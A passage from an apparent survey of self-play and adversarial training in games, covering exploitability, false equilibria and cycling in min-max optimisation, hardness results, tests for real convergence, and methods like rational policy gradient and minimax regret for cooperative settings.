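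Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, improved PPO by removing a source of noise. PPO estimates an action's value partly from what happens later in the game, including both players' random choices. If a player shows heads in matching pennies and the opponent then tosses a fair coin, PPO may record a gain or loss of 1, although heads was no better or worse than tails. In single-agent tasks this noise usually fades as the policy becomes less random, but an equilibrium policy often has to stay random, so the noise can persist. Their method, VRPO, learns a value for each possible action and averages these values using the players' action probabilities, instead of relying on the action that was sampled.

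Fan and Farina tested VRPO on Liar's Dice and the two abrupt games, but not on the other two. Its exact exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of tuned PPO, MMD and PPG, and it used about 5% more computation. Their tuned baselines also did better than those in the original comparison, which confirms that the original results were not the best these methods can do. The study did not include fictitious play or PSRO. In no-limit Texas hold'em, VRPO beat Slumbot by 33 ± 19 thousandths of a big blind per hand over a million hands, which Fan and Farina do not call a decisive win.

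*GARIP* (2026) uses a running average of past policies as a moving reference. With default settings, its exploitability in Leduc poker was 0.074, compared with 0.23 for R-NaD and 0.55 for MMD without any reduction in temperature. The paper does not claim that this lead would hold if every method had its best settings, and it reports ties under those conditions elsewhere. This fits the argument that many apparent differences between algorithms come from tuning.

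*Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that earlier benchmarks, including the five above, require little or no exploration. It provides longer games that do, and in which exploitability can be calculated quickly and exactly. Its training method uses existing data to choose where games start, and regularises towards a moving average of the policy. This reached low exploitability in games where exploration is much harder. However, the paper found that changing the starting positions can bias the equilibrium that the players learn, and it proposes a way to reduce this bias. A likely reason for the bias is that good play with hidden information depends on how probable each hidden situation is, and starting from selected positions changes those probabilities.

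## How training can settle on a policy that is still exploitable

No opponent can exploit an equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game, yet new attackers often beat policies whose training has levelled off. The usual explanation is that training found an equilibrium of a narrower game, limited to the behaviour the two learners tried or could represent.

In the following game, the defender has two policies and the attacker has three attacks. The numbers are the defender's payoffs.

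| | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| D2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

If the attacker never tries A3, the rest of the game is matching pennies. Both players settle on using each of their two options half the time, and the defender averages 0. Neither can gain by changing how often it uses those options, so the policies stop changing. But an attacker who uses A3 against this defender lowers the defender's payoff to −1.5, the average of −3 and 0.

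The defender could have guaranteed itself a better payoff. If it plays D1 with probability p, it averages 2p − 1 against A1, 1 − 2p against A2 and −3p against A3. The lowest of these is highest when 2p − 1 = −3p, which gives p = 1/5 and a guaranteed payoff of −0.6. The trained policy's worst case is 0.9 below that, and the payoff of 0 recorded in training is 0.6 above it. Neither error is visible in the training record, because A3 does not appear in it.

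Trying A3 once or twice might not help. While the defender plays D1 less than a fifth of the time, A1 hurts the defender more than A3 does. An attacker that tries A3 only during such a period learns to avoid it, and may not try it again when D1 becomes common.

### Five causes and how to recognise them

Some policies cannot randomise. *STAY-ON-the-Ridge* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simple game with no equilibrium in which each player always makes the same choice. One player picks θ to minimise the payoff (θ − ω)², and the other picks ω to maximise it, with both numbers between 0 and 1. For example, θ could be where a goalkeeper stands on the goal line, and ω where a shooter aims. The keeper wants to stand where the shot will go, and the shooter wants to aim at the end farther from the keeper. A shooter who can randomise aims at each end half the time. The keeper's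 best reply is to stand in the middle, where the payoff is never more than 1/4.

Now suppose each player is a network that outputs one number, and both follow the slope of the payoff. If they start at θ = 0.4 and ω = 0.6, both move right at the same speed until the shooter reaches 1, and then the keeper catches up. Training stops with both at 1 and a reported loss of 0. Against a new shooter who aims at 0, this keeper's loss is 1, four times the loss it could have guaranteed. If the shooter starts to the left of the keeper, both end at 0 instead. Runs that report the same value but end with different policies are therefore a warning sign. If the keeper then trains against a random mixture of shooters from several runs and becomes much less exploitable, the lack of randomisation probably caused the weakness.

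The attacker may also be too weak, or stuck. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras, 2019) studies games in which each player's network weights determine the probabilities with which it chooses actions in an ordinary matrix game. It shows that training can converge to false equilibria, and that this can happen from a whole region of starting weights. In matching pennies, suppose the attacker wins if the coins match, and gradient updates from its starting weights can never bring its probability of heads below 0.6. The defender learns to show tails every time and wins 0.2 per game on average. A new attacker that always shows tails beats it in every game. Since the value of matching pennies is 0, the defender's average win of 0.2 proves that the original attacker was not a best response. When the value of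 a game is unknown, testers can give the attacker more updates for each defender update and see whether the defender's reward falls.

Third, two similar players may never visit the states where the defender is weak. Policy-gradient training weights each state by how often the players reach it. If a position comes up once in a million games and a mistake there lowers the reward by 1, correcting the mistake raises the average reward by 0.000001. If each game is scored as 1 or -1, the random error in the average over 10,000 games is about 0.01, which is ten thousand times larger. An attacker that can steer towards that position makes the mistake happen in every game. Testers can check for this cause by seeing whether the defender's losses come from positions that are rare in its training games, and whether the attacker does badly against ordinary opponents. Both were true of the attack on KataGo.

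Learning in small steps can miss a distant better response. When a policy is a list of probabilities, small steps are enough because the payoff is an average. Moving 1% of the probability to a response that would gain 1 gains 0.01. This does not hold for network weights. In the goalkeeper game, a shooter at 1 who moves by 0.01 gains 0.0001, although jumping to 0 would gain 1. The slope at 1 is zero, so further training of the same attacker may find nothing, while attackers that start elsewhere win easily. Results that depend this strongly on the starting point suggest that small steps are the problem.

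Finally, an attacker can be so strong that the defender stops learning. If the opening game had another attack, A4, that gave the defender −10 whatever it did, the attacker would always use A4. Every defender policy would then earn the same, so the defender would have no reason to change. This is a true equilibrium of the larger game. But if real attackers cannot use A4, a defender that happened to settle on D1 can lose 3 per game when it could have limited its loss to 0.6. Such a defender has a low, flat reward throughout training and starts to improve only when the testers weaken the attacker.

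### Resting points that are not solutions

The goalkeeper game shows that simultaneous training can stop at a bad pair of policies. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, ask whether the points where it stops are at least local solutions, at which neither player can gain by any small change. They study gradient descent-ascent, the simultaneous update that spirals outwards in matching pennies. For almost all starting points it avoids unstable resting points, but some of the stable ones are not local solutions. Their example is

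f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy

where x tries to lower f and y tries to raise it. Training that starts nearby converges to x = 0, y = 0. If y stays at 0, the payoff is −x²/8, so the x player would gain by moving in either direction. In training this never pays off, because y follows. When x moves to 0.1, y heads towards 0.06, and once it is there the slope pushes x back towards 0.

Freezing y removes this pushback. If both numbers must lie between −1 and 1, a new x player moves to one end and lowers the payoff from 0 to −1/8. The consequences depend on which player is the defender:

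- If y is the defender, its policy is already the best possible. An x player who picks −1 and 1 equally often holds every choice of y to −1/8 or less. Only the reported value of 0 is wrong.
- If x is the defender, no attacker can raise the payoff above 0, so the reported value is safe. But x could have guaranteed −1/8 by randomising between the two ends, so its exploitability is 1/8.

At a false resting point, the pair of policies is not an equilibrium, but the flaw may be only in the attacker's policy.

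The optimistic update, which makes play spiral inwards in matching pennies, does not solve this problem. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that, for small steps, every stable resting point of the ordinary update is also stable for the optimistic one, which has additional stable points. One is the origin when the payoff is x²/2 + y²/2 + 4xy. If x stays at 0, the payoff is y²/2, so the y player, who wants a high payoff, gets the lowest one possible by playing y = 0.

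### A cycle with no resting point on it

Training may also never settle. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, add a small term to the payoff of matching pennies:

f(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

Again x lowers f and y raises it, this time without limits on either number. With very small steps, the players move at these speeds:

speed of x = −y

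speed of y = x + ε(y − y³)

Both speeds are zero only at x = 0, y = 0, so this is the only possible resting point. To find out whether training reaches it, let r be the distance from that point, so that r² = x² + y². The rate of change of r² is 2x times the speed of x plus 2y times the speed of y. The terms in xy cancel, which leaves

rate of change of r² = 2εy²(1 − y²)

The distance grows while y is between −1 and 1 and shrinks while y is outside that range. When ε is small, each lap is almost a circle of radius r, on which y² averages r²/2 and y⁴ averages 3r⁴/8. Growth and shrinkage balance when these averages are equal, at r² = 4/3. Paths on either side drift towards that circle, so unless training starts exactly at the resting point, it ends up circling at a distance of about 1.15.

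Suppose ε is 0.01, the defender chooses x, and an attacker can choose any y from −2 to 2. The payoff averages about 0.002 over a lap, so a smoothed training curve is flat and close to zero. But when x is farthest from 0, the defender loses about 2.3 to an attacker who picks y = 2. A defender that stayed at x = 0 would lose at most 0.0025.

The extragradient update, which takes a trial step before each real one, converges in ordinary matching pennies but can get trapped in a cycle here. Its inward pull is proportional to the step size, so it fades as the steps shrink, while the outward push from the ε term does not. Hsieh and colleagues prove that with suitable shrinking steps, a broad family of methods, including the optimistic, extragradient and alternating updates, behaves the same way near such a cycle. The averaging argument above suggests that a fixed extragradient step larger than ε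 would bring the players to the origin. But the origin is not a solution either, since when x is 0 the y player does better at 1 or −1 than at 0.

Another example from Hsieh and colleagues does have a stable solution, near x = 0.08 and y = 0.4. But a cycle surrounds the solution and repels nearby paths, so noisy training that starts outside the cycle is very unlikely to reach it. They leave open whether cycles like these occur in large-scale training.

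Flokas and colleagues also found cycling in their games. If the starting weights allow the networks to reach the equilibrium probabilities, continuous training conserves a quantity similar to energy in physics, so the players cannot approach the equilibrium unless they start there. With two options each, they repeat the same cycle forever. With more options, and networks of a simple standard form, they repeatedly return arbitrarily close to where they began, from almost every starting point. Finite steps make this worse, because the conserved quantity can then only stay the same or grow. In the two-option case, the players' average probabilities over time still match the equilibrium. To use this result, a developer has to average the probabilities, as in fictitious play, because averaging the network weights can give a quite different policy.

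Whether training settles can depend on the update rule alone. *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment with a very small generative adversarial network, in which one model produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. With the same starting point and step size, simultaneous updates diverged, alternating updates cycled and extragradient updates converged. Adding a penalty on large weights made the simultaneous version converge as well. As the penalty grew, the cycle shrank, then collapsed to a point at a strength between 0.4 and 0.6. A developer can therefore make training settle by adding a penalty, but the players then settle in the penalised game rather than the original one. Reducing the learning rate to zero also flattens the training curve, regardless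 of where the policies are.

### How hard it is to find even a resting point

In ordinary minimisation, gradient descent finds a point where the slope is at most ε in about 1/ε² steps, regardless of the number of variables. Several proofs from 2026 show that, for two-player games in general, no comparable method exists for finding a first-order stationary point, where neither player's slope offers a gain of more than ε. This is a weaker condition than being a local solution.

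Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that finding such a point is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but no known fast general method for finding it. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is one of the hardest problems in the class. An earlier proof from 2021 applied only when one player's choice restricted the other's, while the new one covers players who choose independently, as two separate networks do. Bernasconi and Castiglioni relate the difficulty to cycling. Each small enough step of gradient descent lowers the function it is minimising, but descent-ascent in general has no quantity that improves at every step.

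*Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) gives a second result, which does not depend on any unproven assumption about complexity classes. It applies to methods that learn about the game only by evaluating its payoff and slopes at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of evaluations these methods need grows exponentially with the number of variables, even with unlimited computation between evaluations.

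Small games can be hard too. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, 2026) shows that there is probably no general method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of digits of accuracy, even when each player controls a single number. It also proves that any deterministic method needs at least about 1/√ε evaluations in the worst case to reach accuracy ε. At ε = 0.000001 that is only on the order of a thousand, so for two variables the difficulty matters mainly at very high accuracy. Self-play with one shared network searches for a symmetric resting point, where both players use the same policy. *The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proves that finding one of these is also PPAD-hard.

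These are worst-case results, and a particular contest between two robots may be much easier. But they make it very unlikely that any method is guaranteed to work quickly on every game, so a guarantee of speed must rely on extra assumptions about the game.

### What a local guarantee leaves out

Daskalakis and colleagues gave the first method guaranteed to reach a local equilibrium in games of this kind, under some technical assumptions. Their method, STay-ON-the-Ridge, treats each number that either player controls as a coordinate between 0 and 1. A coordinate is "satisfied" if its owner's slope is zero, or if the slope pushes it against the end of its range. The method then works as follows:

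1. Start with every coordinate at 0.
2. Move the first coordinate until it is satisfied.
3. Add the next coordinate. Move along a curve on which the earlier coordinates stay satisfied, until the new one is satisfied too.
4. If a coordinate reaches the end of its range first, hold it there and continue. If it is the newest coordinate, go back to adjusting the one before it.
5. Stop when every coordinate is satisfied.

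The proof that this path ends relies on how the points where it can switch direction are connected, because no measure of error falls steadily along it. There are finitely many of these points, and each has at most one predecessor and one successor. The path can't revisit a point after the start, because that point would then have a second predecessor, and it can't return to the start, which has no predecessor. It therefore has to end, and it can end only where every coordinate is satisfied.

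In one of the paper's two-variable tests, ordinary gradient and extragradient updates circled forever from almost any start. In the other, they reached the solution only if they started fairly close to it. The new method solved both tests starting from a corner of the range. But it needs second derivatives, which take a lot of computation for large networks, and the hardness results suggest that its path can be extremely long in games with many variables.

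The equilibrium it finds is also only local, in the sense that neither player can gain more than ε by moving a distance of at most δ. This is guaranteed for δ up to √(2ε/Λ), where Λ limits how quickly the slopes change. In the goalkeeper game Λ is 4, so for ε = 0.01 the guarantee covers moves of up to about 0.07 on a goal line of length 1. The method would start with keeper and shooter both at 0, find that both slopes are zero and stop at once. If the shooter then aims at 1, the keeper loses 1. The game's payoff function does not meet the theorem's assumptions, but adding 0.01θ − 0.02ω to it fixes this and barely changes the outcome.

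*Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (Dong, Yao and Zhang, 2026) presents one of two methods from late 2026 that avoid second derivatives. It reaches a stationary point in about 1/ε² slope evaluations, the same rate as ordinary minimisation, if the slopes behave regularly near the attacker's resting points. At a stationary point, however, the attacker may still be far from its best reply. In one of the paper's examples, a model predicts a number x, and the attacker can set the correct answer to any number from −5 to 5 to increase the squared error. When both are 0, the slopes and the payoff are zero, but setting the answer to 5 would raise the payoff to 12.5.

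*Beyond Second-Order Stationarity* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) adds a check for better attacks. After each gradient step, the method tries a random alternative close to the attacker's current choice and switches to it if the payoff improves by more than a certain margin. The margin shrinks as the slopes approach zero, so a lasting improvement eventually exceeds it. Hu and Simchi-Levi prove that the method converges with probability 1, and only to local solutions of a game in which the defender moves first and the attacker responds nearby. The proof assumes that at least one such solution exists and that the matrix of second derivatives is invertible at every stationary point. It guarantees that the number of restarts is finite but doesn't bound it. The random check is like training a fresh attacker on a very small scale, but it searches only nearby attacks, so it could still miss a distant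 one.

### Tests that separate real from apparent convergence

A cross-play matrix is an easy first test because it needs no further training. Testers play every saved defender against every saved attacker. If the policies are cycling, old attackers start to beat new defenders again. Even a safer defender can do worse than an earlier one against a particular attacker, so testers should compare each defender's worst result against the saved attackers. If training has made progress against these attackers, this worst result improves in later defenders.

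The matrix can miss any attack that no saved attacker uses. Suppose a training run on the opening game saved three defenders and three attackers, none of which uses A3. The table shows the defender's average payoff, with a fresh attacker in the last column:

| Defender | Early attacker (20% A1, 80% A2) | Middle attacker (70% A1, 30% A2) | Final attacker (50% each) | Fresh attacker (always A3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
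| Early (80% D1) | −0.36 | 0.24 | 0 | −2.4 |
| Middle (30% D1) | 0.24 | −0.16 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Final (50% D1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 |

The final defender has the best worst-case result of the three against the saved attackers, but tests with the fresh attacker show that the middle defender is safer.

Testers can make the matrix more informative by including policies from separate training runs. Equilibrium policies from different runs are interchangeable in two-player zero-sum games, so if results between runs differ by more than sampling error, at least one run did not reach an equilibrium. In the goalkeeper game, a keeper who settled at 1 loses 1 to a shooter from a run that settled at 0, although the loss within each run was 0. But if every run misses the same attack, the results will agree even though the policies are still exploitable.

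Training fresh attackers against the frozen defender is a stronger test. The training runs should use several random seeds and different starting points, such as random weights, a copy of the defender, and attackers saved during training. A copy of the defender already plays competently, but it may have the same blind spots. An attacker that starts from random weights avoids that problem, but it may need to train against weaker defenders first, as the attacker in Go did.

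The number of seeds limits what a failed search can show. If each attacker has a 10% chance of finding a weakness, ten attackers will all miss it 35% of the time, and it takes 29 to reduce that risk below 5%. If ten attackers all fail, each attacker's chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. These figures assume the attempts are independent. Attackers with the same network design and learning algorithm could all have no chance of finding a particular weakness, and then extra seeds would not help.

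If the attacker's result keeps improving with more compute, the measured exploitability is too low. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the measurement is accurate, because an attacker can make no progress for a long time and then discover a new kind of attack. It can also be stuck where more training has no effect. If a new shooter starts at 1 against a keeper frozen at 1, its slope is zero, so ordinary gradient training will never move it. A shooter that starts at 0.5 moves to 0 and wins. When the curve is flat, it makes sense to use some of the remaining compute to try new starting points or a different attack method.

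A defender that stopped learning because its attacker was too strong can pass all of these tests. In the game with A4, fresh attackers cannot push the payoff below −10, whatever their seeds or compute. To find the problem, testers have to repeat the attacks with tighter limits on the attacker's strength and compare the results with those of a defender trained under the same limits.

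## Games in which the players' interests partly coincide

An equilibrium policy protects the player using it only when the game has two players with exactly opposite interests. That condition does not hold for robots that share a task, games with three or more players, or some methods of training language models against an attacker.

Suppose two robots carry a table around a pillar, and each picks a side without seeing the other's choice. The left side is shorter. Both robots receive the same reward:

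| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Robot goes left | 2 | 0 |
| Robot goes right | 0 | 1 |

This game has three equilibria with different values. Both robots can go left and earn 2, both can go right and earn 1, or each can go left a third of the time, which earns 2/3 on average. Training can therefore stop with both robots going right, since neither gains by switching alone. A robot that goes left, as in the best equilibrium, also earns nothing with a partner that learned to go right. Unlike in a two-player zero-sum game, two training runs can each converge exactly to an equilibrium and still produce robots that fail when paired.

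### Fictitious play that cycles for ever

Robinson's theorem that the averages in fictitious play approach equilibrium also fails outside zero-sum games. *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (Shapley, 1963) gives a counterexample in which each player names 1, 2 or 3. Player one scores a point if the numbers match. Player two scores a point for naming the number just below player one's, where 3 counts as just below 1. Otherwise nobody scores. In the only equilibrium, both players name each number a third of the time, and each scores an average of 1/3 of a point per round.

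Suppose both players are naming 1. Player one is scoring and keeps naming 1, but player two eventually switches to 3. Player one follows to 3, player two moves to 2, player one follows, player two moves to 1, and player one follows, which returns them to where they started. The players repeat this cycle of six runs forever.

The averages don't converge because the runs grow too quickly. Player one switches from 1 to 3 only once player two has named 3 as often as 1. Working through the counts shows that, apart from rounding, each run lasts as long as the run before it plus the run three before it. Each run is about 1.47 times as long as the last, which matches the growth rate Shapley found. The latest run always makes up about 32% of the history, so the averages keep swinging. At one point in the cycle, player one's average is 13% ones, 59% twos and 28% threes. In rock-paper-scissors, the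 runs grow slowly enough that the latest one's share of the history shrinks towards zero, and the averages converge.

In every round of the cycle, one player or the other scores, and in the long run each averages more than 0.4, compared with 1/3 at the equilibrium. But the cycle is a problem for a developer who wants a policy to deploy, because neither the latest policy nor the average approaches an equilibrium.

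Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, simulated a similar game from Shapley's family. Player one's action frequencies were 31%, 60% and 9% after 100,000 rounds, and 39%, 6% and 55% after a million. However, about a third of 100,000 random starting points led to the equilibrium. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) describes a shorter cycle in Shapley's game that contains only the outcomes with the lowest combined payoff. Play that follows this cycle converges, but in the number game it means that neither player ever scores. Each player's average play matches the equilibrium, yet both earn less than they would by playing it, because the correlation between their choices keeps them on the worst outcomes.

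Changing the learning rule may not help. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares continuous-time fictitious play with the replicator dynamic, in which players gradually shift probability towards actions that pay better. It proves that a cycle is stable under one exactly when it is stable under the other, and gives a fast test for stability. One sufficient condition depends only on the order of the payoffs. In a graph of the game's outcomes, an arrow runs from one outcome to another wherever one player would gain by making that change alone. If the arrows form a cycle and none leads out of it, the cycle is stable.

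Shapley thought that fictitious play could fail only in games with elements of both coordination and competition. Foster and Young, in *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, later found that it can also fail in some coordination games. They also found that players who eventually forget old rounds and occasionally act at random coordinate in the long run.

### Self-play with three or more players

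Adding a third player removes the guarantee even if the payoffs still add up to zero. *Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a voting game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three agree, everyone gets 0. Otherwise the two in the majority get 1/2 each and the third loses 1.

It is an equilibrium for all three players to vote 0, and also for all three to vote 1. But a player who votes 0 while the other two vote 1 loses every time. Randomising does not solve this. A player who votes 0 with probability p loses an average of p per game against two opponents who both vote 1, and 1 − p against two who both vote 0. At least one of those losses is 1/2 or more, so no policy can guarantee the equal share of 0 that symmetry would suggest.

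Ge and colleagues prove that a learner can secure an equal share if all its opponents use the same policy and that policy changes slowly enough to model. If either condition fails, there are games in which no learner can. Opponents drawn at random from a large population come close to meeting the first condition. If a site fills n-player tables at random from its N members, and payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a player's expected payoff is within 2(n−2)²/N of what it would be against copies of the members' average policy. For six-player tables and 10,000 members, this bound is about 0.003.

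They then tested self-play against fixed opponents in two games. In the voting game, the opponents voted 1 slightly more often than 0. In the other game, 30 players each choose A, B or C. If more than a fifth of them choose A, then B beats A and A beats C. Otherwise, C beats B and B beats A.

| Game | Opponents' policy | Self-play's result | Payoff from self-play | Payoff from learning against the opponents |
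|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 49% 0, 51% 1 | Always votes 0 in 42–52% of runs | −0.01 in those runs | 0.01 |
| A, B or C | 39.9% A, 60% B, 0.1% C | Always plays C | −12.67 | 1.00 |

The voting game has several equilibria, and which one self-play reaches depends on chance. In the other game, self-play tends toward an equilibrium strategy that loses to the real opponents. Once the learner's copies give up A, C becomes the best choice and they all move to it. But the real opponents keep playing A, which makes C the worst choice. Neither starting self-play from a copy of the opponents' policy nor penalizing departures from that policy prevented either failure.

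The proposed remedy is to learn directly against a model of the opponents. Ge and colleagues use Hedge, a rule under which each action's weight grows exponentially with its total payoff so far. Against fixed opponents, its average shortfall from the best single action shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T games. For opponents that change slowly, Ge and colleagues use a version that tracks recent payoffs. If the opponents change faster, copying another player's previous action can work better.

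These experiments show what can go wrong but don't measure how often it does. Ge and colleagues designed the games to expose the failures and gave the learner the opponents' exact policy. In poker and Mahjong, self-play has produced strong programs. The remedy does not make a policy safe either. In the voting game, the most damaging opponents still won 1 per game from the policy that Hedge learned, as much as they won from the self-play policy.

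### Attackers that stop doing their own part

Now suppose that either robot can drop the table, which gives them both a score of −1 whatever the other does. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the team's, it will drop the table every time. Every defender will score −1, so the test gives no information about the defender, and the defender learns nothing from training against this attacker. Limiting the attacker's force would not help, since it can drop the table just by letting go.

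This is self-sabotage. An attacker that went right would be more useful, because a real partner might well do the same and the defender can guard against it. A defender that always goes left earns 0 with this attacker, but one that goes left a third of the time would average 2/3 whichever side its partner chose.

Sabotage also undermines methods that train a varied set of partners by rewarding agents for scoring well with their own partner and badly with everyone else's. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) measured this by adding a boundary to a simple arena and ending the episode when an agent crossed it, so that an agent could get a low score with an unfamiliar partner by leaving. The paper's method, which trains partly on simulated continuations of real games, produced fewer of these exits than two earlier methods but did not address the incentive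 to sabotage.

### Rational policy gradient

Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, also require the attacker's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. Going right meets this requirement because it is the best choice with a partner that goes right. Dropping the table is never the best choice, so the requirement rules it out. In a two-player zero-sum game the requirement changes nothing, since the strongest attack is already a best response to the defender.

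Searching every possible partner would be impractical, so the method trains one, called a manipulator. The attacker plays a modified copy of the game in which the manipulator takes the defender's place, and it learns mainly to increase its own reward there. Only the manipulator has the goal of making the defender fail. Each update has four steps:

1. Copy the attacker, and let the copy take one or more learning steps with the manipulator as its partner.
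2. Pair the updated copy with the defender and record the defender's reward.
3. Calculate how a small change to the manipulator would have altered that reward by altering what the copy learned. Change the manipulator in the direction that lowers the reward.
4. Let the real attacker take an ordinary learning step with the manipulator.

Step 3 is an example of opponent shaping, in which one learner accounts for how its behaviour affects another's learning. If the defender always goes left, the manipulator learns to go right, because an attacker that trains with it will go right too and fail with the defender. The manipulator cannot teach the attacker to drop the table, since dropping it never increases the attacker's reward. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the attacker.

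The attacker also spends a small part of its training trying to cooperate with the defender, with a weight of 0.1 to 0.15 in the larger games. Otherwise the manipulator could succeed just by keeping the attacker unfamiliar with the defender's behaviour. If the weight is too high, the manipulator loses its influence.

Lauffer and colleagues tested the method on small matrix games, the cooking game Overcooked, smaller versions of the card game Hanabi, and STORM, in which two agents collect red and green coins and score when they meet and produce the same colour. They compared it with self-play, ordinary adversarial attacks and training, and earlier methods for producing varied partners.

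In one Overcooked kitchen, a self-play policy scored 240 with its own partner and 4.6 with an attacker trained by the new method. In self-play, both cooks had learned to move around each other clockwise, but the attacker went anticlockwise. The older methods for generating varied partners produced agents that stood in front of the plate dispenser. Agents trained with one of these methods, adversarial diversity, scored 240 with their own partners and 1.25 with others. Adding manipulators raised the score with others to 240, so good play in this kitchen does not require incompatible habits.

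The table shows average scores in a version of STORM in which agents cannot see each other's positions. The "gap" attack maximises the difference between the score that a helper policy gets with the attacker and the score that the defender gets.

| How the defender trained | Score in training | Ordinary attack | Rational attack | Rational gap attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
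| Ordinary adversarial training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training with a manipulator | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Gap-based training with a manipulator | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The ordinary attacker collected no coins, so every defender scored zero with it. The gap attack found a weakness in self-play that the simpler rational attack almost completely missed, so an attacker can behave sensibly and still be a poor test. The two defenders that held up against both rational attacks were trained with a manipulator.

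The method has no proof of convergence, and its gradient estimates are noisy enough to need large batches. Adding manipulators to adversarial diversity made training about three times slower. The requirement also fails to exclude some unwanted behaviour in games with several moves. For example, a robot might carry the table properly if its partner first taps it twice, and drop it otherwise. If tapping carries no penalty, this is a best response to a partner that taps, so the requirement permits it. The small amount of training with the defender only discourages such behaviour.

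### Minimax regret

Testers can also exclude hopeless conditions by changing what the attacker maximises. Regret is the best reward that any policy could get in a test, minus the reward the defender got. When the attacker always drops the table, the best possible reward is −1 and the defender gets −1, so its regret is 0. When the attacker goes right and the defender goes left, the regret is 1. An attacker that maximises regret therefore chooses the informative test.

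In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker that builds training environments, such as mazes, for a defender to solve. If the attacker is trained only to minimise the defender's reward, it has an incentive to build mazes with unreachable goals. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second policy that attempts the same maze, and rewards the attacker with that policy's best score minus the defender's average, so impossible mazes earn the attacker nothing. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the rewards for success and failure are clearly separated, and some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then any policy with the lowest worst-case regret also succeeds wherever success is possible.

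A policy that minimises worst-case regret can guarantee less reward than another policy would. In the earlier game with attacks A1 to A4, the defender gets −10 against A4 whatever it does, so A4 creates no regret. To minimise its worst regret over the other three attacks, the defender plays D1 with probability 2/5. Its payoff can then fall to −1.2 against A3, although it could have guaranteed −0.6 against those three. Regret alone is therefore not enough for a developer who needs a minimum level of performance.

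Regret can also reward sabotage. The robot that waits for two taps can earn 2 with a partner that knows the signal and −1 with a defender that does not, so its regret is 3, more than any honest partner in the example can cause. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) respond by measuring regret from every state that training visits and adding a bonus for how well the partner does with its ideal teammate. A partner then gains less by becoming useless partway through a game.

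Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, instead restrict which partners the attacker can produce. They train a generative model on games between cooperative simulated agents, freeze it, and let the attacker search its inputs for partners that cause high regret. When the attacker minimised the score rather than maximising regret, it often chose poor partners, such as one that stood still in a corner. In a test with 40 people on two Overcooked layouts, the regret version scored 38% higher than the previous best method on the more complex layout and did not differ significantly from it on the other. The frozen model limits sabotage but also prevents the attacker from finding any weakness that only an unfamiliar kind of partner would expose.

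Minimax regret has a further weakness when some regret is unavoidable. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes a T-shaped maze in which the agent cannot see which branch holds the goal. The correct branch earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so the agent can only guess, and its average regret is 1. Ordinary mazes, which the agent could learn to solve, can cause a regret of at most 0.9, so the attacker keeps choosing the T-maze and the agent never gets enough practice on the others.

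The same thing happened in a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. Sometimes the agent could see the correct lever, and sometimes it had to guess for ten times the stakes. Regret-based training concentrated on the guessing version, and the agent then failed even when it could see the correct lever.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, first trains the agent on the tests with the highest regret. It then keeps the agent's behaviour fixed in the situations those tests produce, and repeats the process on tests the agent can tell apart from them. ReMiDi solved the visible lever game perfectly. On a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, it scored 321, compared with −19 for ordinary regret-based training. The theory assumes that each stage reaches an equilibrium, and the method requires knowing which observations each set of tests can produce. Beukman and colleagues built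 their experiments to contain unavoidable regret. They say such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because existing methods measure regret too imprecisely to get stuck on it.

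## Repeated attack and repair in simulated sports and in Go

When nobody can compute a game's equilibrium, developers can try to approach it by repeatedly attacking a defender and training it to withstand each attack. If a game allowed only a few kinds of attack, this process would eventually cover them all. In Go, new attackers could still beat the defender after nine rounds.

### Simulated sports

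Gleave and colleagues tried a single repair, training a defender further against the attacker that had beaten it. The repaired policy resisted that attacker, but a new attacker trained against it succeeded, though it had to trip the defender instead of confusing it. Czempin and Gleave (2022) report in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* that the repaired policy also did worse than before against a normal opponent.

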